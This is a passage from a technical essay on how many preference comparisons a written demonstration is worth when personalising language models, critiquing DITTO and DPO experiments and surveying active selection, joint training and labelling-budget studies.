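The annotator's goal also matters. Shaikh and colleagues imagine a user who labels pairs "with an ideal set of demonstrations in mind", in effect judging which output is closer to an email they would write. The 16 participants chose the text they preferred. The answers can differ, since someone who writes curt emails may prefer to send a warmer one. Labelling by similarity to the demonstrations helps DPO in this experiment because both kinds of label then have the same target. In ordinary use, training on preferences might produce text that the person likes better than their own writing,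 but that text would fail a test of similarity.

When two outputs are equally far from the person's style, the choice between them may be close to random. If a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the average signal shrinks by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, and a learner that averages over the labels needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many of them. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% are wrong and 6.25 times as many if 30% are wrong, so 500 labels with the higher error rate would be only as useful as 80 correct ones. Shaikh and colleagues do not report how consistent the annotator was, so some of DPO's disadvantage could come from noise.

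### One author out of many

The student benchmark gives an idea of how much the result might vary between people. With seven texts per author, DITTO's score exceeded SFT's by about 15 points on average, but the gap ranged from −7 points for one author to +44 for another. The gap's standard deviation across the ten authors was about 17 points, roughly as large as its average.

The fine-tuned arm starts from SFT, so the number of pairs it needs to match DITTO depends on how far SFT was behind. For two of the ten students, SFT already did at least as well as DITTO, so by that measure it needed no extra pairs. For the student with the 44-point gap, it might have needed thousands. The figure of "more than 500" comes from one person, whose jokes and capitals may be easier or harder to learn than most people's habits.

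The choice of model also matters. Mistral 7B is small and produces rather uniform emails. A model with more varied samples would give an annotator a wider choice, which should help the starting-model arm, but it might also learn more from the four demonstrations. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

### How well the DPO models were trained

Researchers usually know their own method better than the methods they compare it with, and can easily give it more attention. Shaikh and colleagues tuned DITTO with a random search over six learning rates, five training lengths, three values of $\beta$, three intervals between rounds of sampling, three numbers of samples and three mixes of pairs, which makes 2,430 possible combinations. They report no search for either DPO arm, although DPO on a fixed set of pairs needs only the learning rate, the training length and $\beta$, which would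 make 90 combinations.

Perhaps they reused DITTO's settings. That would have been fair in one sense, because they chose those settings on benchmark authors rather than on these emails, but settings that suit DITTO may not suit DPO. DITTO's DPO stage made 40 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a thirtieth of the rate in its SFT stage. That was enough when SFT had already made the model write more like the author. In the starting-model arm, DPO began without that SFT and might have needed larger steps or more of them. Thinking Machines recommends rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for DPO, so DITTO's rate is at the bottom of that range.

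The effect of training length also depends on the budget. DITTO's schedule makes about 960 draws, so each preference pair would come up about twice with 500 pairs and about 19 times with 50. A fixed schedule could therefore train too little on the large budgets or overfit the small ones, and either would distort the curve the experiment is meant to measure.

Better tuning might not help the starting-model arm. If none of the 1,000 outputs contained anything like the author's jokes, the model could not have learned those jokes from the labels at any learning rate. Better tuning could plausibly help the fine-tuned arm, where the outputs were already closer to the emails and the reported result fell just short.

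### The remark about Constitutional AI

In the ICLR version, Shaikh and colleagues added that the result is "especially damning" for methods, such as Constitutional AI, that align a model using only samples from the reference model. They write that preferences over samples that are out of distribution for the user are "essentially irrelevant".

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 as a way to make models harmless without human labels for harmfulness. In the first stage, a model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticises each answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Bai and colleagues then use SFT to train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of responses, and a language model chooses the better one in each pair according to a principle. Bai and colleagues train a reward model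 on those choices and use it to guide reinforcement learning.

The pairs in Constitutional AI therefore come from a model that SFT has already moved toward the desired behaviour. Bai and colleagues give this as a main purpose of the first stage, since it reduces the exploration needed during reinforcement learning. The closest parallel in the email experiment is the fine-tuned arm, where preferences could at least approach DITTO, rather than the starting-model arm, as the remark implies.

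Constitutional AI also differs in using many thousands of automatic labels, so one person's time is not a constraint. Its reinforcement learning stage scores fresh samples from the policy, whereas the DPO arms appear to have used fixed pairs. Its target is a general standard of conduct that a model can already meet when asked. Crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' tests judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human preferences, and an experiment with four emails is very weak evidence against that finding.

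"Essentially irrelevant" is too strong a description even for pairs from the starting model. In Song and colleagues' simulation, DPO favoured a good response that appeared in none of its pairs because it shared features with responses that did. The same could happen to some degree with a person's style.

A narrower criticism is still valid. The model itself rewrites the answers in the first stage, so that stage can supply only behaviour the model can produce when told to. Most instruction-following models can refuse a dangerous request when given a principle that requires it, but a written principle is probably a poor way to convey one person's voice, as the participants' own prompts in the email study suggest. Someone who tried to capture their own style with a constitution would probably run into the coverage problem again.

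### What a fairer test would need

Two arms are too few to separate the effect of the label type from that of everything else that changed. A better experiment would start every arm from the same model and vary one thing at a time.

| Arm | Demonstrations | Judged pairs | Source of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4 | 0 | None |
| DITTO | 4 | 0 | Automatic, redrawn during training |
| DPO, fixed | 0 | 500 | Starting model |
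| DPO, redrawn | 0 | 500 | Latest model, in several rounds |
| SFT then DPO, fixed | 4 | 500 | Model after SFT |
| SFT then DPO, redrawn | 4 | 500 | Latest model, in several rounds |

Comparing DITTO with redrawn DPO without demonstrations would answer the original question, with each kind of label used reasonably. Comparing DITTO with SFT followed by redrawn DPO would show whether a person's judgements are better than DITTO's automatic ones when both methods have the same emails and keep sampling. The two versions of SFT followed by DPO differ only in whether the pairs are redrawn, so the gap between them would show how much redrawing matters. None of these comparisons was possible with the original arms. Methods that choose which pairs to ask about could be added later as stronger competitors.

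Researchers should also tune every arm a comparable amount and report the settings they tried. Tuning is easier for DPO than for DITTO, because a person who judges 500 pairs can set aside 50 to check which settings best predict their choices, while someone with only four emails can hardly spare one. Forbidding this would handicap DPO, but if the test allows it, the 50 pairs should count toward the 500.

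The prompts for the final comparison should be new to all the models. On the ice cream prompt, a DITTO model could win by repeating "EYE SCREAM", which would be little evidence of how well it writes an email on another subject. The judged pairs should also cover as many kinds of email as the demonstrations do. Five hundred pairs spread over 50 prompts might teach more about a person's general habits than 250 pairs on each of two prompts, and a fair test could try both.

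The annotators should have no stake in DITTO and not know what the researchers expect. Each should write the emails, label the pairs and judge the final outputs, which should appear in random order without the names of the methods. Repeating about 50 of the labelled pairs, unannounced, would measure each annotator's consistency. If errors are random and independent, an annotator who contradicts their earlier choice on 18% of the repeats has an error rate of about 10%, and one who does so on 42% has a rate of about 30%.

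Spreading the same number of final comparisons across several people would also give a more precise estimate of the average. Suppose DITTO's true win rate over DPO varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 320 comparisons from one person, the estimate of the average across people has a standard error of about 15 points, because that person may be unusual. With 20 comparisons from each of 16 people, the standard error falls to about 5 points. The test should also train each arm more than once per person, because otherwise a lucky or unlucky run could look like a difference between methods.

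If sixteen people each labelled 500 pairs for each of the four DPO arms that need their own outputs, each person would make 2,000 judgements, or 32,000 altogether. To reduce the labelling, the researchers could assign different arms to different people, which would make the results somewhat less precise, or use smaller label budgets and concentrate on the part of the curve where DPO comes close to DITTO. Either way, they should record how long people spend writing, reading and judging, so that readers can compare the methods by hours of work as well as by number of labels.

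## Getting more out of each preference label

In the email experiment, the author judged whatever pairs a model happened to produce, and the pairs apparently did not change during training. Preference training can get much more out of each label if the pairs come from the model as it improves, if someone chooses which pairs to label, or if the training also uses demonstrations or other people's data.

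### Collecting pairs as the model improves

In the numbers example, judging samples from the latest model let 500 labels locate a target that the starting model's samples could not reach.

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea on a 9-billion-parameter model. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the pairs. The periodic version retrained everything after every 25,600 choices, then sampled from the new model. The online version updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. The periodic and online versions did much better than the offline one.

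Much of the online version's training signal comes from pairs that the judge never compares. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses and the judge compares two of them. The policy then trains on that pair and on the pair of responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. Next it trains on two pairs for each of 64 new prompts, ranked only by the reward model. The policy therefore trains on three unjudged pairs for every judged one. DITTO similarly gets extra training pairs from its labels, but it infers the winner of each pair from who wrote the text.

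Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, with no reward model. This beat offline training but was clearly worse than their main method. DPO has no separate reward model either, so redrawing the pairs alone might save fewer labels with DPO.

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. In the DeepMind algorithm, the training signal for a response is the predicted chance that it beats its partner, minus one half. If one response has a 70% chance of winning, its signal is +0.2 and its partner's is −0.2. Adding a small constant to both, say 0.05, makes them +0.25 and −0.15, so training encourages the likely winner slightly more than it discourages the likely loser. This prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

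The result is weak evidence about budgets as small as 500 labels, which would fill fewer than eight of the experiment's batches. With that few labels, the periodic version would never have updated the model. The saving is tenfold at about 20,000 labels, but extrapolating the fitted curves to smaller budgets suggests that it disappears somewhere between 1,000 and 3,000. This extrapolation is crude, though no more so than the projection of a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

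Very strong preferences cause another difficulty. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that existing online methods work well only when rewards vary over a small range. A possible reason is that the worse response rarely wins when the reward gap is large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins about 5% of the time when the gap is 3, but only about once in 3,000 comparisons when the gap is 8. A learner needs to see the worse response win a few times to tell a large gap from an enormous one, so the number of labels required can grow exponentially with the gap. The paper proposes an algorithm for which this number grows only polynomially.

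### Asking about uncertain pairs

A preference label teaches a learner little if the learner could have predicted it. To find less predictable ones, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to their reward model, each with different random starting weights. The networks' predictions are similar for comparisons that past labels have settled and differ for others. From the 120 possible pairs of sixteen responses, the algorithm selects for labelling the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

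Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use the language model itself to measure uncertainty. They choose the pair with the largest value of

$$\big\lVert \nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2) \big\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward implied by DPO. The matrix $V$ keeps a record of the pairs already chosen, and the subscript means that directions those pairs have covered count for less. A pair scores highly if judging it would push the model's parameters in a new direction. An opening that two emails share therefore adds nothing to their score.

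Longer texts tend to have smaller gradients, so this score would favour short responses. Lin and colleagues therefore scale every gradient to the same magnitude. They also compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers, because a full one can have as many numbers as the model has parameters. They report that, with the same number of labels, their method consistently gives better results than earlier selection methods.

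In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results from testing active selection in online DPO on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their selector picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Win rates were not consistently better than with random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They suspect that samples from the current model are already informative enough.

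Active selection did sometimes prevent damage. In one harmlessness test, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on random pairs lost 9.6 points on average on standard benchmarks, though results varied widely between runs. With active selection, its average score hardly changed. The stronger models showed much smaller differences. Oh and colleagues also found that training against a weak judge could produce win rates above 90% even as benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

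It is unclear why the DeepMind algorithm benefited from choosing its pairs and this one did not. The DeepMind team had a separate reward model, a direct measure of its uncertainty and up to 200,000 prompts. They say earlier work on active selection reported twofold to fivefold savings on narrower sets of prompts.

For one person's style, selection might help simply because the model writes more text for each judgement. For the trait that appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses, writing 16 responses instead of 2 to each of 500 prompts raises the chance that it appears at least once from 10% to 55%. The selector still has to notice it, and the person would probably see it only once or twice.

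In the numbers example, if the person judges the pair with the highest midpoint from each set of 16 numbers, 500 judgements raise the lower bound from about 2.1 to 2.9. That is still below the target of 5, so the learner still needs new samples from a better model.

Some uncertainty is also not worth resolving. A learner may be very unsure which of two terrible emails is better, but it doesn't need to know if it would send neither. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) therefore direct questions toward the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. For a simplified setting with a fixed set of responses, they prove a limit on the total reward lost while learning. At one setting of their algorithm, halving the guaranteed limit on average lost reward takes eight times as many questions, so progress can be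 slow even when the questions are well chosen.

### Close calls or clear differences

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this makes sense if the goal is to measure rewards. The information a choice gives about the size of the reward gap is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the better response wins. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.018 for a gap of 4, so a near-tie is about 14 times as informative.

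In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for DPO. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 models and tested several ways of choosing which pair a large language model would judge. They used each set of pairs both to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train a reward model. The gains below are over the same model before training, on scales from 0 to 1.

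| Pairs used | Average gain after DPO | Gain in reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two probably strong responses | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Probably strong against probably weak | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model against small model, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Uncertain pairs trained a reward model about as well as random ones, with a difference below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. Under DPO, the same pairs did clearly worse than random. This partly reconciles the two papers, because *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* judges its methods by reward model accuracy and by using the reward model to pick the best of several responses. DPO raises the probability of one text and lowers that of another without aiming to measure the reward gap precisely, so it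 benefits when the first is good and the second is bad.

DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for a large gap between the two answers than with 60,000 random pairs, so choosing pairs this way reduced the number of judgements needed by a factor of at least 6 to 12. Some of the improvement may come from copying good answers, because the pool included answers from models larger than the one being trained.

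The method in the last row needed no judgements. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. DITTO similarly assumes that a person's response is better than a model's. This may partly explain why its automatic pairs did so well against 500 human judgements. An email the author wrote differs a lot from a generic one by the author's standards, whereas two generic emails may be almost equally wrong.

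The shortcut produced a poor reward model, and its advantage shrank sharply when Melikidze and colleagues used two related training methods instead of DPO. Even under DPO, most of its gain came from a single benchmark.

### Borrowing from other people

A new user's preferences may resemble those of people who have already given many labels. Few-shot preference optimisation uses this by training one model across many users to infer each person's tastes from a handful of their choices. If everyone's taste matched one of 1,024 known profiles, and each question ruled out half of those remaining, ten error-free answers would identify the right one. But a user whose taste matched none of the profiles would get a model fitted to someone else's.

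*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats a user's own texts as good examples and other users' texts as bad ones. The good and bad texts do not have to answer the same prompt, and nobody has to judge them. But different users' writing has a lot in common. If everyone writes clear headlines, a model that learns to avoid other users' headlines may write less clearly.

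Their method, C-BPO, estimates how much of the other users' writing could have come from the target user, and subtracts that part from the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{own}}^{+} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\big\{0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{others}}^{-} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}}^{-}\big\}$$

The superscripts show whether a loss treats the texts as good or bad, and $\alpha$ is the estimated overlap. Suppose a user opens every email with "Hi everyone", and so do half of other people's emails. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty on the phrase is roughly proportional to $(0.5 - 0.5 \times 1)/0.5$, which is zero. A phrase that appears in 20% of other people's emails but never in the user's gets $(0.2 - 0)/0.5 = 0.4$, so the correction doubles its penalty.

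Ma and colleagues tested this on five writing tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They scored the model's text with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words it shares with what the person wrote.

| Task | SFT on own texts | Naive contrast (KTO) | Naive contrast (BCO) | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
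| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO are existing methods for learning from separate good and bad examples. When they treated everything by other users as bad, they did worse than SFT on every task. C-BPO beat SFT on every task and also beat a DPO method that used samples from the model as the losers, which is closer to what DITTO does.

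This is the best evidence here about individual people, but the average user had between about 260 and 1,300 texts, depending on the task, which is far more than four emails. When Ma and colleagues used less than half of a user's history, using more texts by other people than by the user gave worse results than using equal amounts of each. Other people's texts seem to help only when there is enough of the user's own writing to compare them with. The method also requires access to many people's raw writing, which a private email assistant should not have.

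### Using both kinds of label

A learner can use both demonstrations and comparisons to infer the same reward. Zeng and colleagues treat a comparison as a choice between two responses, and a demonstration as a choice among everything the person could have written. The learner can then look for the reward that best explains both sets of choices.

Standard RLHF trains its reward model on the comparisons alone, without using the demonstrations. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* with two equally good responses. A person writes each response 50 times, but happens to prefer the first in 6 of 10 comparisons. SFT correctly learns a 50% probability for the first response, but RLHF then fits the noisy preference and raises it to 60%. Pooling all 110 choices gives 56/110, or 51%.

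In the example, a demonstration and a comparison are assumed to be equally informative, so adding 4 demonstrations to 500 comparisons would hardly matter. That assumption is reasonable when both responses are already available, but the author's emails helped mainly by showing the model something that the pairs did not contain.

Li, Zeng and colleagues alternate between updating the policy and updating the reward model. Each reward update ranks demonstrations above the policy's current samples, as DITTO does, and also fits the judged pairs. In simulated robot tasks with 10,000 good demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons of weaker behaviour, the method clearly outperformed RLHF. They also trained small language models with 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons. The published version, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025), reports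 that the advantage over existing methods is greatest when one kind of label far outnumbers the other.

In robotics, Palan and colleagues (2019) and Bıyık and colleagues (2022) had already used demonstrations to get a rough idea of the reward, then asked for comparisons to refine it. As Li and colleagues point out, the robots in both studies chose which comparisons to ask for, and the reward was a weighted sum of features that the researchers had picked by hand.

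The numbers example shows why it helps to use the demonstrations first. If the learner samples around the average of the four demonstrations, 50 error-free comparisons locate the target within about 0.1. If the comparisons come first, 500 of them give only a lower bound, and the four demonstrations still leave an error of about 1.

The fine-tuned arm of the email experiment used the better order but still had not matched DITTO after 500 pairs. Style has many dimensions and people make mistakes, so comparisons refine it far more slowly than a single number. Four emails and a little SFT may also have left the model too far from the author's style for the pairs to be very informative.

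Demonstrations that come first in training should stay in use after training on comparisons begins. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, warn that a model can forget what it learned from demonstrations while it trains on comparisons. Their method, LEOPARD, uses both throughout. It ranks demonstrations above everything the learner has done so far, and can also use examples of what not to do and rankings among the demonstrations. They tested it on four simulated control tasks, with 16 runs of each.

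| Task | LEOPARD, both labels | Demonstrations, then comparisons | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | Older method, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 5,020 | 1,790 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | 580 | 849 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −34 | −159 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 3,000 | 1,780 |

The runs with both kinds of label used half as many demonstrations as the demonstration-only runs, plus half of a full set of comparisons. LEOPARD easily beat the two-stage method on all four tasks, but mixing the labels was not clearly better than using demonstrations alone. Most of LEOPARD's advantage therefore seems to come from how it learns rather than from having two kinds of label. The two-stage method did worse than its first stage alone did with twice as many demonstrations, so adding comparisons with a poor method can be worse than collecting more demonstrations.

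Someone applying either joint method to four emails would also have to decide how much weight to give them. Brown and colleagues weight each kind of feedback roughly by its quantity, so if there were also 500 comparisons, the emails could get about 1% of the weight.

### Which change would matter most for the emails

None of these savings comes from one person judging a few hundred pairs.

| Method | Labels | Baseline | Result | Whose behaviour |
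|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online collection with uncertain pairs (Asghari and colleagues) | Under 20,000 | 200,000 fixed pairs | Same performance | Simulated population |
| Large-gap pairs (Melikidze and colleagues) | 5,000–10,000 | 60,000 random pairs | Better performance | General standard, model as judge |
| Active selection in online DPO (Oh and colleagues) | Same for both | Random pairs | No consistent gain | General standard, model as judge |
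| C-BPO (Ma and colleagues) | About 260–1,300 own texts, no judgements | SFT on the same texts | ROUGE-1 higher by 0.012–0.034 | Individual people |
| Joint training (Li and colleagues) | 10,000 demonstrations, 20,000 comparisons | RLHF with the same labels | Higher reward | Simulated robots |
| LEOPARD (Brown and colleagues) | Half a set of each kind | Demonstrations, then comparisons | Higher reward on all four tasks | Simulated control tasks |

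Of these changes, redrawing the pairs from the latest model would probably most affect the comparison between four demonstrations and 500 preference pairs. It is the only one that directly addresses the starting model's poor coverage and keeps the comparison intact. Choosing better pairs from the starting model helps only if that model sometimes writes something close to what the author wants. C-BPO and joint training both use the author's own texts, so they would show how to improve on four emails rather than whether judgements can replace them.

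The size of the change is much harder to predict. In the starting-model arm, more fixed pairs brought no visible improvement, so even 5,000 of them might have achieved very little. Treating 500 labels collected online as equivalent to 5,000 fixed ones would therefore be a poor way to estimate the gain. Online collection could do far better than 5,000 fixed pairs if the first 50 or 100 judgements moved the model slightly toward the author's style, because the next batch would then offer better choices. If those first judgements were mostly arbitrary choices between two equally stiff emails, the later batches would be no better than the first.

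## How many comparisons one demonstration is worth

A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and 500 choices carry at most 500 bits. The responses themselves add nothing about the person choosing, because the model wrote them.

A person's own writing can carry more information. If a model gives a text the probability $p$, the text carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. For example, if the model gives a typical token a probability of one in eight, or 3 bits per token, a 60-token email carries 180 bits. Since a comparison carries at most one bit, the email is worth at least 180 comparisons. The similarity to the email experiment, where DPO had not caught up after 125 comparisons per email, is a coincidence, so this count doesn't support that result.

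### Bits about the person

Most of the 180 bits describe the occasion: which day, which place, that there will be ice cream. The learner needs only the part that helps it predict the person's *next* email. One way to estimate that part is to ask how much more probable the email becomes once the person's style is known:

$$\log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{person}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

The number of bits saved by knowing the person's style, averaged over their emails, is a KL divergence. If knowing the style reduces the average from 3 bits per token to 2.7, then only 18 of the 180 bits in a 60-token email concern style. The learner also has to work out which features of the email reflect style. From one email in capitals, it can't tell whether the author likes capitals or was just excited about the subject.

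Comparisons fall short of their limit too. A choice that the learner could have predicted with 90% confidence carries only 0.47 bits on average, and many choices are more predictable than that. In the earlier example where each response is a number, the person always prefers the larger of two numbers from the starting model. After a few labels, a new choice can be informative only if its midpoint is higher than every midpoint so far. For the $i$-th pair the chance of that is $1/i$, so 500 choices carry on average at most

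$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{500} \approx 6.8 \text{ bits}$$

Mistakes reduce the total further. If a person chooses wrongly at random in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, a choice carries at most

$$1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from 44 occupations compare finished pieces of work from their own fields, and two experts agreed on the better one 71% of the time. If all the disagreement came from independent random errors, each expert would be wrong about 18% of the time and a judgement would carry a third of a bit. Some of it must come from differences in taste, which would not count as noise for a learner that wants to match one expert. The experts also gave detailed reasons for their choices, and a written reason can carry much more than one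 bit.

A training method also cannot make up for missing information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that nothing computed from a set of labels can hold more information about the person than the labels do. DITTO's extra pairs therefore contain nothing new about the author.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that building such pairs can be entirely pointless. They consider a variant of SPIN with a linear loss in place of the logistic one. Its average update is then identical to that of SFT, because the part that comes from the model's own samples cancels:

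$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The logistic loss gives more weight to pairs the model still gets wrong, so the samples no longer cancel. DITTO uses this loss along with older samples, and it beat SFT on the author benchmarks with the same seven texts. Since two methods can get different results from the same information, experiments are needed to find how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, and the answer depends on the method as well as the kind of label.

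### The break-even price

Suppose one demonstration improves the model as much as $k$ comparisons do. If a demonstration costs $c_D$ and a comparison costs $c_P$, demonstrations are the cheaper choice when

$$c_D < k\,c_P, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad k > \frac{c_D}{c_P}$$

In the email experiment, $k$ was above 125 for one author, so writing an email was a better use of that author's time than making judgements, unless it took at least 125 times as long as one judgement.

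Actual prices differ by far less than that. Raghavendra and colleagues quote earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written training example and $0.67 for a human preference label from a Google Cloud annotation service. They describe the ratio as between 1 and 2, although these figures give 0.75 to 1.5. At these prices, four demonstrations cost $2 to $4 and 500 comparisons cost $335.

Those prices probably don't apply to careful writing. The estimate for demonstrations comes from a 2021 paper on benchmarks. Shaikh and colleagues paid the participants in their email study $30 an hour, and at that rate $0.50 to $1.00 pays for one or two minutes of work. That is long enough to write a 23-word note about a cancelled seminar, but probably not an email asking an advisor for feedback. It is certainly not long enough for a GDPval task, which took a professional about seven hours on average.

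But expert judgement also takes a lot of time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, reports that GDPval tasks took an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to grade. At that rate, an expert would spend nearly two hours on each comparison.

| Kind of work | One demonstration | One comparison | $k$ needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels at quoted prices | $0.50–1.00 | $0.67 | 0.75–1.5 |
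| Labels generated by GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | 2.1 |
| Summaries of book passages, with reading time | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.6 |
| Professional tasks in GDPval | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 3.7 |

The ratio stays below 4 for tasks that take between a minute and a working day, probably because judging a long piece of work means reading it, and reading time grows with length much as writing time does. If so, the figure of 125 could be 30 times too high and four emails would still take less time than the comparisons they replace. An error in the ratio is therefore less of a worry than a value of $k$ that holds for only one author.

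### A budget of minutes

Someone training a model on their own emails can compare the two methods by how much time they take. The next table shows how long an email can take to write before 125 comparisons are quicker. The 15-second speed is a guess at how long it takes to compare two very short emails, and the other two speeds are the measured ones used earlier.

| Time per judgement | Break-even time per email |
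|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 31 minutes |
| 57 seconds | 2 hours |
| 419 seconds | 14.5 hours |

Even at the fastest speed, the author could spend half an hour on each of the four emails in the experiment, which average about 43 words.

If the person has one hour, and takes 5 minutes to write an email and 57 seconds to judge a pair, they can write 12 emails, judge 63 pairs, or write 4 emails and judge 42 pairs. Writing needs a $k$ of only 5.3 to break even, but this may not justify writing all 12 emails, because $k$ is an average over the first four and the student benchmark suggests that later ones are worth less. To decide whether to write a fifth email, the person needs to know how many comparisons it would replace, and no experiment has measured that. Writing 4 emails and judging 42 pairs could easily be the best use of the hour, particularly if the pairs are outputs from a model that has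 already learned from the emails.

Demonstrations can also take much less than 5 minutes to produce. Shaikh and colleagues suggest taking them from a user's existing interaction logs, so the only work is choosing them. Editing a model's draft is also quick, and it produces both a demonstration (the edited text) and a preference pair (the edited text and the draft), since the person presumably prefers their own version.

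Computing costs are small by comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues put GPU rental at $1.75 an hour, so a 15-minute DITTO run would cost about $0.44, less than the quoted price of one human preference label.

### Dividing a larger budget

Comparisons become more valuable relative to demonstrations as the number of labels grows. Raghavendra and colleagues ran over 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, and solving school maths problems. They used between 100 and 20,000 labels, of which all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none were demonstrations and the rest were preference pairs. They trained each model with SFT on the demonstrations, then DPO on the pairs. They started from pretrained-only models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and assumed every label cost the same.

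With fewer than about 1,000 labels, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. As budgets grew, the best split gave a larger share to preference pairs, often three-quarters. Leaving out demonstrations hurt results because of the cold-start problem. The pattern was similar when KTO replaced DPO.

In summarising, helpfulness and maths, models trained on 5,000 labels, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as models trained on 20,000 labels, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

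| Total labels | Demonstrations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

Raghavendra and colleagues present this as a gain from a better split, but the larger budget contains more labels of *both* kinds. The extra 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 pairs apparently achieved nothing. If a demonstration were always worth $k$ pairs, the two rows could be equal only if

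$$1{,}250k + 3{,}750 = 15{,}000k + 5{,}000$$

which gives $k = -0.09$. No sensible fixed exchange rate fits these results. Either the models had learned nearly everything they could from demonstrations long before the fifteen-thousandth, or that much SFT left them in a worse position to learn from pairs.

In the sweep, models with budgets above 10,000 labels did better when preference pairs replaced a large share of the demonstrations. If swapping 7,500 demonstrations for 7,500 pairs improves a model, those demonstrations were worth less than one pair each on average. In maths, even the best split improved only modestly on SFT alone.

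Part of the pairs' advantage is that each one contained a response as good as a demonstration, plus a bad one to avoid. For the helpfulness task, Raghavendra and colleagues used the highest-rated response to a prompt as the demonstration, and made pairs with the highest-rated response as the winner and the lowest-rated as the loser. When someone compares two emails from the starting model, neither is likely to sound like them, so the winner is unlikely to be as good as a demonstration.

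The maths pairs also required more data than was counted. The model that wrote them was trained on 1,000 worked solutions, which were left out of the budget for a model trained only on pairs.

Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated different prices, with a demonstration costing anywhere from a fifth as much as a pair to ten times as much. At most of these prices, it was still worth buying some demonstrations and then mainly pairs. Spending heavily on demonstrations made sense only with a small budget or when writing a demonstration cost much less than judging a pair.

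### How exact the split has to be

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated this kind of sweep in search of a range of good splits instead of the single best one. With $r$ for the share of the budget spent on demonstrations and $P(r)$ for the resulting performance, a split counts as near-optimal at tolerance $\epsilon$ if

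$$P(r) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,\max_{r'} P(r')$$

The experiments used the same four tasks, models with up to 14 billion parameters, and budgets of up to 15,000 labels in most settings. They covered both DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several new samples from the model against each other. At a tolerance of 10%, the near-optimal splits for most tasks spanned 55% to 75% of the range from no demonstrations to only demonstrations.

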